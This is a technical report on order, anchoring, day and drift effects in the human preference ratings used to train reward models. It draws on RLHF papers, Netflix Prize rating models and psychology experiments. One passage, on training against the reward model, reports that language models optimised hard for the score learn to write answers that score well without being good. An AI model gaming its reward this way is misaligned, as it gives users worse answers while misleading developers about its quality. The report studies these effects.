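# Order, anchoring and drift effects in the human ratings used to train reward models

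## How human preferences become training data for a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a language model's answer to a prompt and returns a number for how good it is. Developers train it on the judgments of paid raters, who read answers, usually two at a time, and mark the better one. The reward model learns to predict those choices. Developers then use its scores in place of human ratings to train the language model on far more answers than people could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

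Raters work in long runs, and when people judge many items in a row, the previous item, the day and the hours already spent can all shift a judgment. A sequence effect is any dependence of a judgment on when the rater made it or on what the rater judged before it. Psychologists have documented sequence effects in laboratory tasks, and the effects are large in the film ratings of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how subscribers would score films. Direct measurements in reward-model data are scarce, so much of the case for sequence effects there rests on inference from these other settings. How well these findings apply to reward-model data depends on what raters do and how developers use their choices.

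### One rater's sitting

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preferences for an early assistant. A rater from a crowdwork site types a message, such as a question or a request to edit a document, and receives two answers. The rater picks the more helpful and honest one and rates the strength of the preference on a scale. The conversation continues from the chosen answer, with two new answers to each follow-up the rater types. The rater typically makes about four of these comparisons, then starts a new conversation.

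A few raters can produce most of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that roughly twenty raters had produced about 80% of their data. If the same share applied to their first dataset, which held some 86,000 comparisons, those twenty made an average of around 3,400 each.

The work also continues for weeks. In the last phase of the Anthropic project, the developers gave the raters a newly trained model about once a week for five weeks. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches. The early batches serve partly for calibration, and the buyer discards more of them than of the later ones. A rater's standards therefore have time to change between comparisons, over an afternoon, and over a whole project.

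Some developers ask for rankings of more than two answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. On each screen, a contractor ranked four to nine answers to one prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each screen gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same screen were not independent, and when the developers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

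### From choices to scores

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a simple example. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that molecules in the air scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths. Answer B attributes the color to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks A, and the choice enters the dataset as a preference label, a record that the rater judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better.

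To get from labels to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Give answer A the score a and answer B the score b. The chance that a rater prefers A is then a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Then b − a is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%.

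Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model so that it outputs one number instead of a next word. For each label, training computes the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, making larger corrections for choices that the current scores made unlikely. After tens of thousands of labels, the network can score answers that no rater has seen.

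Developers often discard the strength of a rater's preference. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons that raters had marked with the weakest grade and weighted the rest equally. Meta used preference strength for Llama 2, adding a margin that required a wider gap in scores when the preference was strong. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale. With equal weights, a hesitant choice that a small nudge might have reversed counts as much as an obvious one.

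The reward model can now train the language model. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's word probabilities move away from those of its starting version. They do this because a language model optimized hard for the score can learn to write answers that score well without being good. Bai and colleagues saw significant failures of this kind when they trained for much higher scores.

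The labels have uses besides reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also generated several answers to a prompt, most often 16, and used the reward model to pick the best ones to show to raters. Direct preference optimization leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference data (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Errors in the labels therefore matter for this method too.

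### What a label should depend on

The training formula takes in a prompt and two answers, but has no term for who the rater was, when they rated, which answer was on the left or what they had just read. The usual training procedure therefore assumes that the chance of a rater picking one answer over the other depends only on the prompt and the two answers.

The assumption allows for inconsistent raters. A rater who would pick A 73 times in 100 fits it, provided that this rate doesn't change with the time of day or the quality of the previous pair. Problems arise when the rater's choices vary systematically with such conditions. Chat data adds a complication because the prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation, and a rater may properly judge an answer in light of what the assistant wrote two turns ago. The previous conversation and the rater's mood are not proper influences,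 but within one conversation the proper and improper influences are hard to tell apart.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF makes a broader assumption, that each person has a preference between the answers and that the rating task validly captures it. They think this plausibly holds where one answer is clearly better, but weakens where the question is ambiguous or depends on values, because people then construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They list presentation order among the factors that can systematically shift labels and that a reward model should not learn.

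Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how much such influences could affect the ratings. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. But these rates don't separate any sequence effects from differences of taste, carelessness and close calls.

### The separate effects

A judgment can depend on its circumstances for several reasons, which writers do not always distinguish. This report uses the terms as follows.

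| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Using a recent item, rating or displayed number as the reference point for the present judgment | A buyer sees an asking price of £400,000 and guesses that the house is worth something close to it |
| Assimilation | A shift of the present rating towards the previous item or rating | A teacher who has just given an essay 9 out of 10 gives the next one 8, when it would normally get 7 |
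| Contrast | A shift of the present rating away from the previous item or rating | The same teacher, fresh from a superb essay, gives the next one 5 instead of 7 |
| Day effect | A shift shared by the ratings one person gives on one day | A diner in a bad mood marks down every dish on Monday and is back to normal on Tuesday |
| Rater drift | A slow change in a rater's standards or use of the scale over a session, weeks or years | A driving examiner grows stricter over the first year in the job |
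| Side bias | A tendency to prefer the answer shown first or second within a pair, whatever its content | A guest tastes two glasses of the same wine and keeps preferring the first |

Anchoring is a process, while assimilation and contrast are directions in which a rating can move. A strong essay can serve as the reference point in both of the teacher's cases, and whether it raises or lowers the next mark has to be measured. A day effect becomes a session effect when the ratings come from a single sitting. It differs from drift in its pattern over time. A rater who is grumpy all afternoon shows a session effect, while one who grows steadily less patient shows drift. Side bias is the only entry that is not a sequence effect, since it comes from the layout of the current pair and would occur even if the rater judged only one pair.

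RLHF researchers have themselves suspected drift. Bai and colleagues computed Elo scores for their models, a chess-style rating based on how often raters preferred one model to another, and found the scores closer together than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but added that the pool of raters might have changed, or that the raters' expectations might have changed because they had been working mostly with better models. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, states more generally that preferences "drift during and after labeling", and gives this as one reason why the theory that would justify a single reward score does not strictly apply.

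### Scores and choices

All but one of the examples in the table involve scoring a single item, whereas a preference label records a choice between two. This difference affects which of the effects can do harm.

With scores, the rater grades one answer by itself, say from 1 to 5. The InstructGPT contractors gave answers an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and also ranked them. With choices, the rater compares two answers to the same prompt. Scores and choices can look alike on the screen, because a choice may also be recorded as a number. On a common five-point scale, 1 means that A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so the rater had to favor one answer. On both scales, the number shows how the two answers compare but not whether either is good, since a rater can prefer A when both are wrong.

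A person's scores and choices do not always agree. Ghafouri and colleagues cite preference reversal, a classic finding in psychology in which people choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. A developer who switches between the two formats therefore cannot expect the same data.

According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reducing them to a chosen and a rejected answer and keeping the scores as supplementary data. This helps protect against some sequence effects. If a rater's generous mood adds one point to every answer, scores of 6 and 3 become 7 and 4 and the choice stays the same, though not every effect cancels out completely. The protection is also weaker when developers build the pairs from scores. For the UltraFeedback dataset, they paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, so anything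 that changed one score but not the other could have changed the pair.

### The place of human preferences in 2026

In 2022, a reward model trained on human comparisons was central to the recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, but it is now one part among several. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single sequence of stages, through the large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that DeepSeek R1 made prominent in 2025, to 2026 recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. Much of the newer training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, or on rewards graded against a written rubric, as "a standard stage of post-training".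 NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports such a stage for both of its models.

Human judgments remain useful where no program can settle which answer is better, as with tone or clarity. Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant method for aligning language models with human goals and values. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid workers. Many teams use AI feedback, meaning labels from a language model instead of a human rater, to avoid the expense of human data. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

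For its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its verdict as text, and cited work in which such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones. The training data included human preference annotations from HelpSteer3 and some synthetic safety data. It also included part of a public collection of votes from the Arena website, where visitors compare chatbots. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture for its RLHF stage. A sequence effect in those human labels could therefore affect more than one model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a generative reward model also selects the best of several candidate answers as chat examples for the language model to imitate.

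This newer practice still uses single scores. The reward for training Nano's reward model depends on how well it predicts both the ranking of two answers and a separate helpfulness score for each. Where people supply those scores, a rater's unusual generosity or harshness on a given day can enter the training data directly, because there is no comparison to cancel it.

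## Day effects and drift in the Netflix ratings

Film ratings are single scores too, and they show how much one person's generosity can vary from day to day. In October 2006 Netflix, then an online film-rental company, published about 100 million dated ratings by its subscribers. It offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict a set of hidden ratings 10% more accurately than its own recommender system. To make accurate predictions, the contestants had to model some of the psychology of rating, because the number of stars a user gives depends on the user's habits and the day as well as the film.

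### The data and the contest

Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, count 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 anonymous users. Each rating is a whole number of stars from 1 to 5, and the last date from December 2005. The average user rated 209 films, but five rated more than 10,000 each. Netflix deleted or altered some ratings and dates to protect customers' privacy, which may blur daily patterns a little.

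*The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), a report by Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, describes the design of the test. Netflix set aside each user's last nine ratings, or fewer for users with under 18 ratings, and divided these 4.2 million ratings at random into three sets. Contestants received the ratings in the Probe set and had to predict those in the Quiz and Test sets. Netflix posted scores for the Quiz set on a public leaderboard and used the Test set to award the prize. The contestants were therefore mostly predicting later ratings from earlier ones.

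The contest used root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Squaring makes one error of two stars count as much as four errors of one star. Feuerverger and colleagues report that predicting every rating with the film's average gives an RMSE of 1.0540 on the Quiz set. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9514, and the winning entry of July 2009 scored 0.8554. More than 50,000 contestants had spent almost three years trying to reduce Cinematch's RMSE by about 0.1, so differences in the third decimal place mattered to them.

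### Koren's baseline, term by term

*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) separates a rating into two parts. One part reflects how well the film suits the user's taste. The other, the baseline, covers everything that does not depend on that match, such as how harshly the user rates or how popular the film is. Most of the sequence effects in the data belong to the baseline.

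The simplest baseline has three terms and ignores time:

predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and the biases b_u and b_i are how far the user's ratings and the film's ratings tend to lie above or below that average. In Koren's example, the overall average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a user called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average user. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

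Many users have few ratings, so a plain average could reflect chance rather than habit. Koren therefore penalizes large biases when fitting the model. In the simplest version, he adds up the user's deviations and divides by the number of ratings plus 10. If Joe's ten ratings are 0.6 stars too low on average, his estimated bias is −6/20, or −0.3. With 200 such ratings, it would be −0.57.

Koren then lets the biases change over time, starting with the films. A film can come back into fashion, for example when one of its actors appears in a new release, but its reputation should not change from one day to the next. Koren divides the period into 30 stretches of about ten weeks and gives each film a separate correction for each.

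Users need two kinds of change. The first is slow drift, which Koren models with one extra number per user, α_u, multiplied by a measure of the time between the rating and the user's average rating date:

dev_u(t) = sign(t − t_u) · |t − t_u|^0.4

In this formula, t is the day of the rating and t_u is the user's average date. The deviation is negative before that date and positive after it. Koren chose the exponent of 0.4 by testing on held-out ratings, and it makes the deviation grow more slowly further from the average date. The deviation is 6.3 for a rating made 100 days after the average date and 15.8 for one made 1,000 days after. If Joe's α is −0.02, his ratings are 0.13 stars lower after 100 days and 0.32 stars lower after 1,000.

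The second kind of change is sudden. Koren noticed that a user's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value, and that this clustering does not carry over to other days. He therefore added a term b_u,t for each user and day, which is a day effect as defined earlier. Users rated films on 40 different days on average, so the model has about 19 million of these terms. With so many terms, many depend on very few ratings, which makes the penalty on large values especially important. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, found that users most often gave only one or two ratings in a day.

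The last addition concerns how widely a user spreads the stars. Some people give nearly every film a 3 or a 4, while others use the whole scale, and one person may do either on different days. Koren multiplies the film's bias by a scale factor c_u(t), made up of a stable value for the user and a correction for the day. The complete baseline is:

predicted rating = μ + b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t + (b_i + b_i,period) · c_u(t)

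To extend the *Titanic* example, suppose drift and the film's ten-week correction are both zero, but Joe is in a generous mood one Saturday and rates everything 0.4 stars higher than usual. The prediction for that day rises from 3.9 to 4.3. If Joe also bunches his ratings together that day, with a scale factor of 0.6, the film's advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 and the prediction becomes 4.1. The generous mood raises the predictions for all films equally, so only the scale factor changes the gaps between them.

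### What each term gains

Koren measured the baseline's accuracy after each addition. The last column of the table gives the reduction in mean squared error (the square of the RMSE) as a share of the static model's error.

| Baseline | RMSE | Fall in RMSE | Share of static squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: overall mean, user bias, film bias | 0.9799 | – | – |
| With film bias by ten-week period | 0.9771 | 0.0028 | 0.6% |
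| With slow user drift | 0.9731 | 0.0040 | 0.8% |
| With a term for each user and day | 0.9605 | 0.0126 | 2.5% |
| With the scale factor | 0.9555 | 0.0050 | 1.0% |

The day terms reduced squared error by 0.9731² − 0.9605² = 0.0244, which is 2.5% of 0.9799² and about three times the reduction from slow drift. The order of the steps cannot explain the difference, because Koren added drift first, so drift was credited with any variation that both could explain.

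The straight-line form of the drift was not to blame either. Koren also tried a spline, a flexible curve that could rise and fall several times over a user's history. The spline did better than the line without day terms, with an RMSE of 0.9714, but adding day terms made the two almost equal, at 0.9603 for the spline and 0.9605 for the line. Much of what had looked like complicated slow change was apparently a series of short-lived shifts.

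The 2.5% gain is small partly because most of the remaining error comes from differences in taste, which no baseline can predict. Adding the user's general harshness or generosity to the film's average, which gives the static baseline, reduces squared error by about 0.15. Adding the day terms reduces it by a further 0.024, about a sixth as much. Correctly predicting daily shifts with a typical size of 0.16 stars would bring the same improvement. The actual shifts are probably larger, since most day terms were estimated from very few ratings and many of the hidden ratings fell on days for which the model had no day term.

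Koren introduced the stable and daily parts of the scale factor together, so the improvement from 0.9605 to 0.9555 partly reflects permanent differences between users in how they use the stars. The figures do not show how much of it comes from changes between days.

### Why day terms help on other days

Contestants often asked Koren how a term for one past day could help predict future ratings. He answered that the model sets the term to zero on any day without known ratings and predicts from the user's lasting habits. The day terms improve the estimate of those habits by absorbing short-lived shifts that would otherwise distort it, which Koren calls a kind of data cleaning.

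The cleaning matters most when a user has rated many films on one unusual day. Suppose Joe rated 21 films on his generous Saturday, on average 0.6 stars above what the films' biases would predict. On nine other days he rated one film each, on average 0.4 stars below. Across all 30 ratings, his average deviation is +0.3 stars, so Joe looks generous and the prediction for *Titanic* is 4.5 stars. If each of the ten days counts equally, the average is −0.3 and the prediction is 3.9. A fitted model's prediction would normally fall between the two, depending on its penalties. The day terms let the model give the 21 Saturday ratings together less than 21 times the weight of a single rating from another day.

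Day terms could also improve predictions directly. Netflix had drawn the Probe, Quiz and Test sets at random from the same last few films of each user, so some hidden ratings were made on the same day as a known one. The model could then use the known rating to estimate the user's mood that day. Koren's figures combine the direct and indirect benefits. Only the indirect benefit is useful for a reward model, because the developer wants to know which answer is better in general, not how a rater felt on a particular day.

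### Day effects in models of taste

A baseline that leaves out users' tastes may overstate the day effect. If Joe rates ten films from a favorite genre in one evening, all ten ratings will be high, and the baseline can account for them only through a positive day effect. A model that includes Joe's liking for the genre can predict the high ratings without any day effect.

Koren's main model, timeSVD++, does include taste. It builds on SVD++, which describes each film and each user by a list of numbers. One number might reflect how much comedy a film contains and, in the user's list, how much that person likes comedy, but the numbers come from fitting the model to the ratings, and many have no obvious meaning. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the match between film and user. SVD++ also takes into account which films a user rated, regardless of how many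 stars they gave. In timeSVD++, the biases change over time as in the baseline, but without the scale factor. The numbers that describe users also change over time, while those that describe films stay fixed.

With 200 numbers per film, timeSVD++ had an RMSE of 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for SVD++, a 2.5% reduction in squared error. The same kinds of time-dependent bias had reduced the static baseline's squared error by 3.9%. The improvement over SVD++ was still larger than many contestants had achieved by making their models more elaborate. With 20 numbers per film, timeSVD++ had an RMSE of 0.8891, lower than that of SVD++ with 200.

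These results combine changes in bias with changes in taste. Töscher and colleagues, whose team BigChaos had merged with Koren's, separated the two more clearly by adding time terms one at a time to a model of the SVD++ type. Their scores come from the Probe set:

| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Taste and static biases | 0.8974 |
| With biases by user and day and by film and period | 0.8919 |
| With user tastes that vary by day | 0.8911 |
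| With film characteristics that vary by period | 0.8908 |
| With time-dependent effects of which films a user rated | 0.8905 |
| With two sets of terms for the number of ratings that day | 0.8886 |

The shifting biases brought most of the improvement, and daily changes in taste added very little. This suggests that people's standards, or their use of the stars, change from day to day much more than their tastes do. Adding the shifting biases removed about 1.2% of the squared error, whereas film periods and day terms together had removed about 3.1% in Koren's baseline. The comparison is rough because the models and test sets differ. The smaller reduction fits the suspicion that part of the baseline's day effect reflected which films people rated on a given day, but a real shift in ratings remains.

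### Films rated in bulk

Adding the number of ratings a user gave on a given day improved the baseline by more than all the previous time terms together. Piotte and Chabbert (2009), the third group in the winning team, developed this variable and call it frequency in *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*. They also tried the time since the user's first rating, the distance from the user's average or median rating date, the corresponding measures for the film, and the date itself, but found frequency among the most useful.

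Their explanation starts from how people used the site. Netflix invited new subscribers to rate films they had already seen, so that it could learn their preferences. Later, many users rated a film only when they had just watched it. The data don't record when users watched films, but a long list of ratings from one day must include films seen long before. One user rated 5,446 films in a single day. A user's only rating of the day is more likely to be for a film watched the night before.

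Koren added frequency to the baseline as a correction to the film's bias. He grouped the days by the logarithm of the number of ratings and gave each film a separate correction for each group. With his settings, the groups were 1 to 6 ratings, 7 to 45, 46 to 308 and so on. The RMSE fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, although automatic tuning of the model's settings accounted for 0.0016 of the drop. The baseline now beat Cinematch by a wide margin without using information about individual taste.

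Koren did not think this result was a sequence effect, in which people grow more lenient or more careless as they work through a long list. First, frequency helped when it corrected the biases of films but not those of users, whereas a tired or lenient user should shift the ratings of all films in much the same way. Second, most of the benefit disappeared once the model included taste. In a model that predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films, frequency lowered the RMSE only from 0.8885 to 0.8870, a 0.3% reduction in squared error, compared with 5.7% in the baseline.

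His theory is that frequency reflects which films come to mind. People who love a popular film remember it for years, while those who dislike it forget it. When users rate in bulk long after watching, the admirers give the film five stars and the others don't rate it. The pattern is reversed for a notoriously bad film. People who hated it remember it as an example of what they don't want to see, and those who quite enjoyed it don't think of it. The film's average then differs between bulk days and ordinary days even if nobody's opinion has changed. A model that accounts for users' tastes can already predict which users are likely to like the film, so the correction adds little.

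Koren presents this as a hypothesis and notes that Netflix could have checked it against unreleased data, such as how long after watching a film a user rated it, or whether the user was answering a questionnaire. Preference data can have the same problem. If raters pick their own tasks or write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, long and short sessions may contain different material, so a difference between their labels might not be due to fatigue.

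### Why ratings from one day cluster

Koren gives three possible reasons why ratings cluster within a day: the user may be in a good or bad mood, the day's ratings may influence one another, or a different member of the household may be using the account. Another contestant, Gavin Potter, built the second of these, anchoring, into an entry. According to a 2009 Communications of the ACM news report on Koren's work, four stars can mean "great" or merely "so-so", depending on the user's mood or on other films seen recently.

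A change of person is not a sequence effect, unlike mood and mutual influence, because each member of the household might rate with perfect consistency. Piotte and Chabbert saw one term in their model as a way to handle shared accounts. The model gives each user a main set of tastes and a second set, whose weight can change every day. If two people share an account but only one of them rates on a given day, the daily weight can switch the model between their tastes. The term also improves predictions for people who change their minds, so we can't tell from its usefulness how common shared accounts were. Piotte and Chabbert say they chose some of their predictors because they improved accuracy, not for any psychological reason.

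Koren looked for regular patterns by weekday and season and found none that noticeably improved his predictions. Such patterns may exist, since Töscher and colleagues included a small correction for the day of the week among their many predictors, and Feuerverger and colleagues mention weekday and seasonal effects. But they were evidently much weaker than the shifts specific to one user on one day, which a general weekday correction would not have captured.

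Researchers cannot use the Netflix data to separate the effect of mood from the influence of one rating on the next, because each rating has a date but no time of day, so the order of ratings within a day is unknown. Yahoo!'s music ratings are more precisely timed. *The Yahoo! Music Dataset and KDD-Cup’11* (Dror, Koenigstein and colleagues, 2012) describes hundreds of millions of ratings of tracks, albums, artists and genres, which were used in a 2011 contest. According to *Yahoo! Music Recommendations*, the timestamps are fine enough to analyze the ratings session by session. A researcher could therefore compare two sessions by the same user on the same day. If ratings cluster within each session but differ between the two, a mood that lasts all day is not enough to explain the pattern.

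Of the three causes, shared accounts should matter least to a reward-model developer, because hired raters don't share an account as members of a household might. The other two could affect anyone who rates for hours. The Netflix figures therefore make day effects plausible in scores of language-model answers, though the effects may differ in size. Netflix subscribers rated for themselves, without training or written guidelines, and were often recalling films they had seen months or years before, whereas paid raters have instructions and can see the answer they are judging.

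### The jump of early 2004

Some shifts affected all users at once. Early in 2004 the average Netflix rating rose abruptly from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considered three explanations. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films by improving Cinematch or the website. It might have changed the meaning of the stars, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it" for five stars, which would make five stars easier for a film to earn. Or a wave of new subscribers with less demanding taste might have joined.

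The third explanation failed because users who had been rating since before 2003 also showed the jump. To examine the other two, Koren fitted a timeSVD++ model and tracked its two parts separately. The part that measures the match between user and film rose steadily from early 2004, as expected if the recommendations kept improving. The baseline part made a single clear jump at the same time. Koren concluded that the matching had improved, but that something else had also shifted the whole rating scale. He conjectured that this was a change of labels, but he had no record of one. Three years later, Feuerverger and colleagues still described the cause as unknown.

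The baseline has no separate term for a shift that affects everyone, so a general jump in ratings shows up in the film corrections, the users' drift or the day terms, where it can look like a change in individual users. A developer who rewrites the rating guidelines mid-project could cause the same confusion. Thirty raters would all appear to drift in the same week, and only a dated record of the new guidelines would show why.

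Koren applied the same method to a slower trend, in which films received higher ratings the longer they had been in the dataset. This might mean that older films were better or that people chose them more carefully. The 2004 jump complicated the comparison, so he used only the ratings of films that had been in the data for at least 1,500 days, about 44 million. Among these, the match between user and film kept improving as films aged, but the baseline did not rise. Koren took this as a sign that people will watch a new film even if it doesn't quite suit them, but are choosier about old ones.

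Later work on music has also found that averages can rise for reasons unrelated to quality. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) traced rating inflation in a music discovery app to differences in how users rate and to the effects of personalized recommendations. Users' habits varied so much that an item's average depended more on who had rated it than on how good it was.

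## How the previous item shifts the next rating

The Netflix ratings can't show whether one rating affected the next, but psychologists have studied that question since the 1950s in experiments where they choose the items and their order. Ratings in these experiments depend heavily on what a person has just judged, but the direction of the shift varies with the task.

### Mild acts and grave acts

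In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci asked people to rate how evil various acts were. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) describes one of these acts, poisoning a neighbor's dog because its barking is a nuisance. People showed a contrast effect, rating it worse when it followed mild acts, such as stealing a hotel towel, than when it followed grave ones, such as using guns on striking workers.

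Context can affect more than how people use a scale, though the two groups may have thought equally badly of the poisoner and only stretched the scale to fit the list. Vinson and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Olivola and Sagara that is harder to explain by scale use, because participants gave no ratings and instead chose between a safer option and a gamble with more lives at stake. They were more willing to gamble when the events they had observed were mostly small disasters, and less willing when many of the events had high death tolls. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often blue stimuli appeared shifted the boundary of what people called blue. The mix of colors also changed how similar people judged two colors to be, a task that involves no category labels.

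Parducci's own explanation is range-frequency theory, in which a rating is a compromise between two ways of placing an item in its context. The range value R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items. The frequency value F is its position in the ranking:

R = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

F = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

J = wR + (1 − w)F

Here s is the item's actual magnitude, r is its rank from the bottom, N is the number of items, and J is the resulting judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w has to be estimated from experiments, and *theories of contextual judgement* puts it at about 0.5.

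Suppose the poisoning has a severity of 5. In a mostly mild list, the five acts have severities of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. In a mostly grave list, they have severities of 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Both lists run from 1 to 9, so R is 4/8, or 0.5, in each. But the poisoning ranks fourth in the mild list, where F is 0.75, and second in the grave list, where F is 0.25. With equal weights, J is 0.625 in the mild list and 0.375 in the grave one, which gives ratings of 6.6 and 4.4 on a 10-point scale. A single extreme item can also change the rating. If the worst act in the mild list had a severity of 17 instead of 9, R would fall to 0.25 and the poisoning's rating would fall from 6.6 to 5.5.

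This theory predicts that a rater who has spent the morning on weak answers will overrate a mediocre one. However, it treats the context as an unordered set, so it doesn't explain why the most recent item should matter more than one from half an hour ago.

### Judging by the last item

In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) give the previous item a special role in their explanation of an old puzzle. An experimenter plays ten tones of different loudness and numbers them from 1 to 10. The experimenter then plays them in random order, asking for the number each time and giving the right answer afterwards. People do badly at this even when they can easily tell any two neighboring tones apart. Their answers convey about 2.2 bits of information per tone, equivalent to identifying four or five tones without error. The limits for pitch and saltiness are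 similar, and spacing the items more widely barely helps once people can tell neighboring items apart.

Stewart and colleagues think people have no reliable long-term memory of how loud tone 7 is. In their account, listeners instead judge how much the current tone differs in loudness from the last one and add that difference to the last tone's number, which they have just learned. Listeners make mistakes partly because traces of earlier differences mix with the current one.

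For example, suppose three successive tones were 3, 8 and 5. The step from 8 to 5 is −3, and the step before it, from 3 to 8, was +5. If a tenth of the earlier step leaks into the present one, the listener perceives a step of −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 and answers, on average, 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 instead of 5. This equals 5 + 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 × 3, so the answer moves towards the previous tone, 8, and away from the one before it, 3. Stewart and colleagues estimated a leakage of about 0.11 from the last step in their own experiment, with smaller amounts from earlier steps. The model reproduces the assimilation to the previous item, and the weaker contrast with items before it, that several laboratories had reported.

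The listeners got feedback after each tone, but people who rate language-model answers seldom learn the right score, if there is one. Without feedback, the model of tone judgment assumes that listeners start each judgment from their own last response, including any error in it. In a simulation by Stewart and colleagues, removing feedback raised the information that the previous response carried about the next one from 0.05 to 0.82 bits and lowered the previous tone's contribution from 0.16 to 0.03 bits. The contrast with earlier tones also turned into assimilation, as it does in experiments without feedback. If the theory applies to reward-model data, a rater's scores should depend more on the rater's own recent scores than on the quality of the recent answers.

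One experiment supports the idea that people need the previous item to judge the next one, and are not merely distracted by it. Stewart and Chater had listeners identify eight levels of loudness, each played at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous item had less influence on the answer, and accuracy fell. If the previous item were only a distraction, accuracy should have improved.

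Other evidence suggests that people remember something more lasting. When experimenters changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, listeners' answers still leaned towards the previous day's numbering. In *Is absolute identification always relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected that the model doesn't predict how long people take to answer. They had also found that accuracy rises after a large jump in loudness, and thought the model could fit this result only by fitting others less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates its size. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* also count against the model. Both sides accept that sequence effects exist but disagree about their cause. Stewart and colleagues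 knew of no experiment of this kind without strong sequence effects.

The direction of the effect is less consistent. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong sequence effects when people sorted stimuli into categories instead of giving them numbers. According to Vinson and colleagues, the usual effect in such tasks is contrast, so people are more likely to label a medium-sized item "small" after a large one. A five-point quality scale resembles both tasks, because its points are ordered numbers that often have labels such as "acceptable" and "good". A developer therefore can't predict from the laboratory results which way raters will err.

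### Opposite pulls from the last item and the last response

A loud tone usually gets a high number, so if the next rating is high, an experimenter can't immediately tell whether the previous tone or its number was responsible. DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, tried to separate the two by regression. In the tasks they studied, listeners chose any positive number to express how loud a tone seemed. The regression predicts the logarithm of that number from the logarithms of the present sound pressure, the previous sound pressure and the previous number.

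DeCarlo and Cross compared results from three earlier experiments, by Cross in 1973, Ward in 1973, and Jesteadt, Luce and Green in 1977. A positive coefficient means that the rating shifts towards the previous tone or number, and a negative coefficient means that it shifts away.

| Experiment | Previous tone, with the previous number left out | Previous tone, with the previous number included | Previous number |
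|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | +0.055 | −0.026 | +0.133 |
| Ward | +0.177 | −0.111 | +0.598 |
| Jesteadt, Luce and Green | +0.100 | −0.104 | +0.382 |

In all three, the previous tone's coefficient changes sign when the regression includes the previous number. Without that number, an analyst would report assimilation to the last item instead of contrast.
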